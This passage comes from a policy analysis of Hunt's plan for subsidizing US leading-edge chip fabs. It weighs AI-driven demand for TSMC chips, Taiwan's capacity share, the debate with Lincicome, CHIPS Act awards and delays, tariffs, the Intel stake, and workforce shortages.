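When Hunt wrote, phones and personal computers used most leading-edge chips. In the second quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI processors, brought in 66 percent of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 22 percent, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Demand for 3 nm chips at first came mainly from phones and PCs, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. The firm estimates that AI accounts for just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will account for 86 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

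This strengthens Hunt's case for putting leading-edge logic first, because a new leading-edge fab would now mainly make chips for the AI systems he considered a security concern.

It also makes 5 percent growth look far too low. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by slightly more than 40 percent in 2026, though some of this comes from higher prices rather than more wafers. Yet Hunt's forecast for wafers at a single node was, if anything, high. *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (TechNode, 2026) puts TSMC's 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 85 to 95 percent of world capacity at 5 nm and below. If that holds at 3 nm, the world could make about 200,000 wafers a month at most, while Hunt expected demand for 276,000 three years earlier. However, TechNode reports that TSMC still can't fill all its orders, so demand is higher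 than capacity.

The number of fabs depends more on the American share of demand. Since Hunt measured demand by location, an AI processor in a Texas data center counts as American demand. If the United States now uses half of the world's leading-edge wafers instead of a quarter, his method gives eight or nine fabs at a cost of about $46 billion, which is more than his budget. Half is an illustration, but a quarter is probably too low for AI chips. TSMC should also get a larger share of the fabs than he proposed, since it makes most of these chips.

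More logic fabs wouldn't necessarily mean more AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, the main limits on AI chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips. One DRAM fab with 6 percent of world capacity now looks small for a country that builds so many AI data centers. Logic wafers have since become scarce too, and SemiAnalysis counts TSMC's 3 nm capacity among the biggest constraints.

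### Taiwan's share in 2026

Taiwan still dominates advanced chipmaking, and its economics ministry estimates that it will have about 85 percent of production below 5 nm in 2030 and about 80 percent by 2036, with the rest in the United States, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026). The ministry seems to count only TSMC, since its figures leave no room for Samsung or Intel. The economist Lien Hsien-ming expects less than 15 percent of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026).

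SemiMedia cites a higher estimate from TrendForce, a market research firm, that the United States will have 28 percent of the world's advanced capacity by 2030. The forecasts probably differ because of how "advanced" is defined, since the term often includes older nodes and fabs that Intel uses for its own chips.

The United States looked stronger even in 2021 if "advanced" covers all logic chips at 16 nm and below. Hunt's appendix gives it about 760,000 WPM of that capacity, against 970,000 for Taiwan. By September 2025, Taiwan had 1.55 million and the United States 840,000, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, which counts everything below 20 nm. The two sources may classify some fabs differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Taiwan pulled further ahead after Hunt wrote. Companies were building or planning fabs that would add 620,000 WPM in the United States and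 470,000 in Taiwan.

These totals also include fabs that make only their owners' chips, so fabless firms couldn't use those fabs to replace lost supply from TSMC. The OECD expects more than half of all American capacity, including for older chips and memory, to remain in such fabs after the planned expansion.

### Why Hunt wanted to act early

Hunt opens his report with William Shockley, a pioneer of the transistor, who left AT&T in 1955 to start a laboratory in Mountain View, California. Engineers followed him, and the area became the center of the chip industry. This is an example of path dependence, in which a small decision at the right time has large and lasting effects. Hunt hoped the first new fabs would likewise attract suppliers and engineers, making it easier to build more.

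He also thought that delay would be expensive. The cost of building a leading-edge fab rises by about 10 percent a year, so after a decade a fab would cost 2.6 times as much, and a $4 billion subsidy would have to grow to more than $10 billion. Hunt expected demand to grow by only 5 percent a year, so each fab would also need a larger share of the market to pay for itself. That favors companies and countries that already have a lead.

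But rising costs also weaken his case. If path dependence is strong, a temporary subsidy should be enough, yet by his own figures the government would have to pay again for each new generation. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) concluded that Congress would probably need to invest more to keep leading-edge fabs in the country. Four years later, TSMC still expects its new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. These fabs may attract suppliers, but TSMC doesn't expect this to make them as profitable as its Taiwanese fabs any time soon.

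If the later subsidies never came, the United States would lose the leading-edge supply that was Hunt's main reason for building the fabs, but the fabs built with the first subsidies would still be useful. Leading-edge fabs eventually become legacy fabs, and Hunt points out that some of the capacity in short supply in 2021 was two decades old and had made the most advanced chips when it was new.

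### Would American fabs make Taiwan less safe?

The journalist Craig Addison popularized the idea that Taiwan's chip industry is a "silicon shield". China and the United States both need the chips, which gives China a reason not to attack and the United States a reason to defend the island. If this is right, a plan that lets America meet all its own demand could make war more likely. Hunt doesn't discuss this objection, though his target of 100 percent makes him especially open to it.

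Colley Hwang, president of the Taiwanese technology publisher Digitimes, told the Taipei Times (2024) that such fears were misplaced. He saw expansion abroad as an opportunity and argued that Taiwan could build fabs in other industrial countries without giving up its lead. TSMC's plans so far support him. The company is building 13 leading-edge and advanced packaging fabs in Taiwan, and Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July 2026 that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

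This is a good answer to the fear that Taiwan will lose its industry, but only a partial answer to the fear about deterrence. The United States could become less willing to fight for Taiwan once it had enough chips for its military and its main AI companies, even if Taiwan still made most of the world's supply. If the ministry's forecasts are right, that point is some way off. Taiwan would still make 80 percent or more of TSMC's newest chips in the 2030s, so a war would badly hurt the American economy. The United States would therefore keep most of its economic reason to defend Taiwan, and the US fabs Hunt wants would make up for only part of the loss.

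## Were the subsidies needed, and what have they achieved?

Hunt's plan assumes that chipmakers wouldn't build enough advanced fabs in the United States without government money. By February 2022, the House and Senate had each approved $52 billion for chips but hadn't agreed on a single bill. That month, the *Wall Street Journal* published a debate on whether to spend the money, *Should the U.S. Government Subsidize Domestic Chip Production?* (Hunt and Lincicome, 2022). Hunt took the opposite side from Scott Lincicome, who directed economics and trade research at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank.

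### The debate with Lincicome

Lincicome thought chipmakers were doing well and would build without subsidies. The American share of world production had fallen since the 1990s, but the industry's output, research and capital spending had all grown. Intel, Samsung and TSMC were expanding in the United States, and forecasters expected about $80 billion of private investment in American chipmaking through 2024. Hunt answered that, apart from a few small research facilities, none of the fabs under construction would be able to make leading-edge logic or DRAM when they opened. He argued that decades of government support had made fabs cheaper to run in Taiwan and South Korea, and that American subsidies would offset the difference.

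Hunt had been less certain in his report a month earlier. He wrote that the three companies' plans "appear to be contingent" on the subsidies, citing Intel's threat to drop its new fabs. A company seeking billions of dollars has a strong incentive to make that threat. Hunt accepted that if the companies would build regardless, the government could save the money for later generations of chips.

Lincicome also argued that the subsidies couldn't replace Taiwan's output after an invasion. He is right about the world's supply. Hunt cites an industry estimate that $50 billion would raise the American share of world capacity only from 12 percent to 13 or 14 percent. But Hunt's goal was to meet American demand for the newest chips, which is a much smaller target. Lincicome was closer on timing. He expected subsidized fabs to open in 2025 at best and more likely in 2026 or 2027, while Hunt's plan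 had them making 3 nm chips in 2023.

They also disagreed about the danger. Lincicome called an invasion of Taiwan "a remote risk", while Hunt saw "severe risks" of disruption within a decade, but neither gave a probability. Lincicome added that companies worried about Taiwan can pay to move production themselves. This is the weakest part of his case, because a chipmaker considers its own losses from a war but has little reason to consider those of the military or other industries.

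Lincicome feared that subsidies would contribute to a chip glut, perhaps as early as 2023. Hunt replied that they would change where companies built but not how much. That is hard to believe when the payments are worth billions of dollars per fab. In any case, the industry now has a shortage rather than a glut. The Congressional Research Service reports that chip sales in March 2026 were 79 percent higher than a year earlier.

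Lincicome recalled that in earlier trade disputes, American tariffs on Japanese and Korean memory chips had hurt American computer makers. Hunt thought national security justified the risk of such disputes. But he warned in his report that challenging China's subsidies at the World Trade Organization, which he and his co-authors had suggested in 2021, could backfire on a country with chip subsidies of its own.

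Lincicome and Hunt both used China as a warning. Lincicome said China's chip industry had received billions in aid and was still years behind, and he thought American firms could become just as dependent on aid. Hunt repeated his warning that without subsidies the United States could end up in China's position in 2030, when a single fab might cost more than $50 billion.

Lincicome and Hunt both thought untargeted money was a bad idea. Lincicome objected to "broad, strings-free" subsidies and to the billions that Congress had set aside for older chips because Detroit's carmakers use them. Hunt also wanted most of the money kept away from older chips, though he ended by asking Congress to fund the program in full.

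### Porter's question about customers

Lisa Porter, a former deputy undersecretary of defense who testified beside Hunt in July 2021, objected on different grounds that putting a factory in the United States doesn't make its chips secure (Porter, 2021). Hunt later made a similar point about the Trusted Foundry Program. Porter wanted the government to work with industry on measurable security standards and to be extremely cautious about subsidizing supply. She also opposed export controls, the other half of Hunt's proposal, because she thought they encourage rivals to build their own technology.

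Porter's point about security does little to weaken Hunt's argument, because he wanted American fabs mainly so that supply would continue in a crisis. She also acknowledged that relying so heavily on TSMC in Taiwan was not resilient.

Porter then asked whether TSMC's customers would move much of their work to an identical fab in the United States if someone built one. In his calculations, Hunt assumes they would. According to Thomas (2021), in *House Hearing Airs Cases For and Against Semiconductor Funding Surge*, David Isaacs of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, answered at the hearing that subsidies had to remove only enough of the cost difference for buyers such as Apple and Amazon to want a second source. Intel later had trouble finding customers, which suggests that Porter was right to raise the question.

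### How the awards compare with Hunt's plan

The Commerce Department announced its first final award in September 2024, two years after Congress provided the money. The table compares the main awards with Hunt's plan, using his estimate of $5–6 billion in subsidies for each logic fab. Each award is a maximum, and companies receive most of the money as they build.

| | Hunt's plan | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
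| Intel | 1 fab, $5–6 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Samsung | 1 fab, $5–6 billion | $4.7 billion |
| TSMC | 2 fabs, $10–12 billion | $11.6 billion, about $5 billion of it in loans |
| DRAM | 1 fab, $5–10 billion | $6.4 billion to Micron |
| Legacy logic | 2–5 fabs, $4–9 billion | About $3 billion for current and mature nodes |

The awards closely matched Hunt's proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service, 59 percent of the direct funding awarded by January 2025 went to leading-edge logic, and Hunt had proposed 62 percent. Micron got the memory money, as he had suggested. CSET's *Recommendations to the U.S. Department of Commerce* had set out the same order of priorities, but many others wanted leading-edge chips too, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Hunt's plan shaped the awards.

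Hunt left out what may be the largest subsidy, a CHIPS Act tax credit worth 25 percent of the cost of building and equipping a fab. Congress raised it to 35 percent in 2025. On the $32 billion fab in his calculation, the higher credit could be worth about $11 billion, nearly twice the $6 billion he thought would be enough. The government got roughly the program Hunt wanted, but at a much higher price. Todd Fisher, former chief investment officer of the CHIPS Program Office, puts the grants and tax credits together at about $100 billion.

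By April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (GAO, 2026). Intel had received $7.9 billion of this. Eleven companies had completed 24 construction and production milestones, all before the deadlines in their contracts. Another 125 were still in progress, nine of them behind schedule.

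### Where the fabs stand

Most of the large projects are late:

| Fab | First planned opening | Revised date | Main reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona (first) | 2024 | 2025 | Too few skilled workers to install equipment |
| TSMC, Arizona (second) | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertainty about the award, then AI demand |
| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Slow federal funding |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Weak demand |
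| Micron, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Labor and supply shortages |

These dates come from the Congressional Research Service's July 2026 review. Samsung has since missed its revised date too. Micron may be less far behind than it appears in the table. GAO describes an unnamed company that pushed two projects back two years to add another elsewhere that would open sooner. The description fits Micron, which received an extra $275 million in 2025.

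TSMC's fabs in Arizona are also behind on technology. The company planned the first for 5 nm chips, which were no longer the newest by 2025. The second is due to make 3 nm chips from 2027, two years after Hunt expected 2 nm production to begin. Neither is a leading-edge fab by his definition, although both can make chips that American companies badly want.

Intel has come closest to Hunt's target. In late 2025 it began production in Arizona on a process called 18A, which competes with other companies' 2 nm nodes. But Hunt wanted fabs that could also protect companies such as Nvidia, and Intel still needs outside customers. In July 2025 it said it might cancel its Ohio project if it couldn't find more outside customers. Two months later it agreed to make products that work with Nvidia's AI systems. It was still building in Ohio in June 2026.

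### Packaging still leads back to Asia

The United States has little capacity for the advanced packaging that AI processors need. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* warns that chips made in American fabs may still have to go abroad for packaging. Many of TSMC's Arizona chips probably do. Amkor, a packaging company with a $407 million award, has delayed its Arizona plant from 2027 to 2028. Until plants like this open, the United States will still depend partly on Taiwan.

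Hunt asked Congress to fund packaging and long-term research as well as fabs. The government has done much less for packaging and research. Nine of the 49 projects with manufacturing awards involve assembly, testing or packaging. In January 2025 the Commerce Department also awarded $100 million each to three packaging research projects, but it has since canceled or paused that program's awards, according to GAO. It also canceled a $7.4 billion award for a national chip research center, saying the nonprofit running it had been set up illegally. GAO found no detailed plan for replacing the center. Altogether, the department has withdrawn $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress provided for research.

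### Shares and tariffs instead of grants

President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to get rid of the CHIPS Act and said tariffs were a better way to bring fabs to the United States. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that a grant of "4% or less" of a project's cost seemed more appropriate. Samsung's award was nearly 13 percent. TSMC and Micron got below 4 percent by promising to invest more. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no award that the government had publicly cut.

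A tariff helps American fabs by making foreign chips more expensive, so chip buyers pay for it instead of taxpayers. It could give companies a reason to order from a fab in Arizona or Ohio, which grants to chipmakers don't do directly. But many of those buyers are the American technology companies that Hunt wanted to protect, and they would pay more for years until there were enough American fabs to supply them. Lincicome says something similar happened with the memory tariffs.

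The government handled Intel differently, turning $8.9 billion of funding into a 9.9 percent share of the company in August 2025. Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was meant to discourage Intel from selling its factories, and the government can buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel gives up majority control of the factories. In exchange, the Commerce Department removed Intel's remaining construction milestones. The department now counts all six of Intel's projects as complete because the company has spent enough on them, according to GAO, even though the Ohio fab won't open until 2030.

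Giving up the milestones for shares is a poor trade by Hunt's standards. He cared where the fabs were, and the milestones were the government's main way to ensure its money produced fabs in the United States. The shares may keep Intel in manufacturing, but they don't commit it to opening a fab by a particular date. They also give the government a financial interest in one of the three companies competing to make advanced logic chips, the kind of entanglement Lincicome and Porter both warned about.

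### Did the subsidies cause the building?

Mike Schmidt, one of the two people who ran the CHIPS Program Office, says in ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026) that the AI boom made a huge wave of fab construction inevitable somewhere in the world, and that the subsidies helped bring a good share of it to the United States. He says the tax credit also helped, as did the fact that the biggest buyers of chips are American.

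Fisher says his office pushed TSMC to commit to three fabs because the company likes to build in large clusters. Once it had three, he expected it to add a fourth and eventually a sixth without more grants. This strategy relied on the path dependence Hunt describes. TSMC later expanded its plans, but Fisher attributes that to demand. The industry had expected to reach $1 trillion in annual sales around 2030, and he now expects it to get there in 2026.

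Schmidt and Fisher are judging their own work, but other evidence supports them in part. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes, found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate first passed the funding. Hiring costs money, so it is better evidence than a press release. The finding also weakens Lincicome's argument, because some of the investment he cited in 2022 as proof that companies didn't need subsidies may have depended on subsidies they already expected.

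However, demand seems to have influenced the schedules at least as much as grants did. TSMC sped up its second fab when orders for AI chips grew. Intel delayed its Ohio project by four years despite having one of the largest awards. Fisher regrets that his office could do little about demand beyond urging Apple, Nvidia and others to buy American-made chips, though it did pay some of the cost of adapting designs to a different manufacturer.

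The Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* (2026) is a less useful criticism of the program. It calls the program's delivery "poorly calibrated" but puts the cost at $280 billion, which covers the whole law, including general science funding. The manufacturing fund was $39 billion.

The subsidies probably brought some TSMC and Micron fabs to the United States that would otherwise have gone to Asia or come later. Before 2022 even American chipmakers were building mostly abroad, and it would be a surprising coincidence if they had changed their plans for other reasons just as Congress offered to pay. The evidence doesn't show how many fabs the subsidies brought, or how much of the effect came from the grants rather than the larger tax credit, which companies received without having to negotiate.

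A better test may come soon, because the tax credit covers only fabs that begin construction before December 31, 2026, unless Congress extends it. If TSMC and Micron keep starting new American fabs after it expires, that will meet Hunt's condition for saving the money, at least while the AI boom lasts.

### Who will work in the fabs?

Hunt thought the subsidies could fail for lack of experienced engineers. He testified that 40 percent of semiconductor workers in the United States were foreign-born, but that figure, from Hunt and Zwetsloot, covers only high-skilled workers. The share for the whole workforce is probably lower.

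Hunt (2022), in *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent*, estimated that his plan would need 27,000 workers, assuming 3,000 in each of seven new logic fabs and 6,000 in one new DRAM fab. He then applied the existing share of noncitizens in each type of job, which was 22 percent for engineers and software developers and 11 percent for low-skilled technicians, and estimated that about 3,500 of the workers would be foreign. He thought the true number would be higher because new fabs need an unusual number of experienced engineers.

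These engineers matter because much of their knowledge comes from years of running an advanced fab, and they can pass it on only by working alongside new staff. American universities couldn't fill the gap quickly, because graduates need years of training on the job and foreign students earned two-thirds of the master's degrees in relevant subjects. Hunt's proposed special visas would have brought in experienced Taiwanese and South Korean workers and offered them a path to citizenship. At 1,000 visas a year, the program would have taken three and a half years to admit the 3,500 people in his estimate. He wanted a cap so that companies would save the visas for their most important employees.

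Congress had not created such a visa by April 2025, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) was still proposing a "Chipmaker's Visa". Companies can use the general H-1B visa for skilled workers, but its annual limit has barely changed since 1990, apart from 20,000 places added in 2004 for people with advanced American degrees. About 70 percent of applications succeeded in 2014, and fewer than 20 percent did for fiscal year 2025, according to Marketplace's *New era of semiconductor manufacturing clashes with dated immigration laws* (2024).

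Hunt's estimate of 27,000 workers covered the people who would run the fabs, but the first serious shortage was of people who knew how to install the equipment. In 2023 TSMC said it couldn't find enough of them in Arizona and planned to bring workers from Taiwan. The local construction unions objected. They settled in December 2023, when TSMC reportedly agreed to support a training program and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad. TSMC got experienced Taiwanese workers into Arizona, as Hunt wanted, but the shortage had already helped delay the fab by a year.

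Workforce training has also been slow. Thirteen companies won a total of $293 million for workforce programs, but by April 2026 the government had paid out only $11.2 million, to four of them, according to GAO. Dan Kim, the CHIPS office's former chief economist, would probably see this as a mistake. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS*, he says he once asked the head of SK hynix what the South Korean government did that helped chipmakers most, and was told it was investment in the workforce. Hunt and other supporters of the CHIPS Act usually emphasize Korean subsidies instead.

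Forecasts of the worker shortage have grown. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected 67,000 unfilled jobs by 2030, and a newer analysis in the Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* forecasts between 127,000 and 157,000. CNAS supports the visa but cautions that such estimates deserve scrutiny. Companies could fill some of these jobs by paying more, but higher wages won't quickly produce engineers with ten years of experience in an advanced fab.
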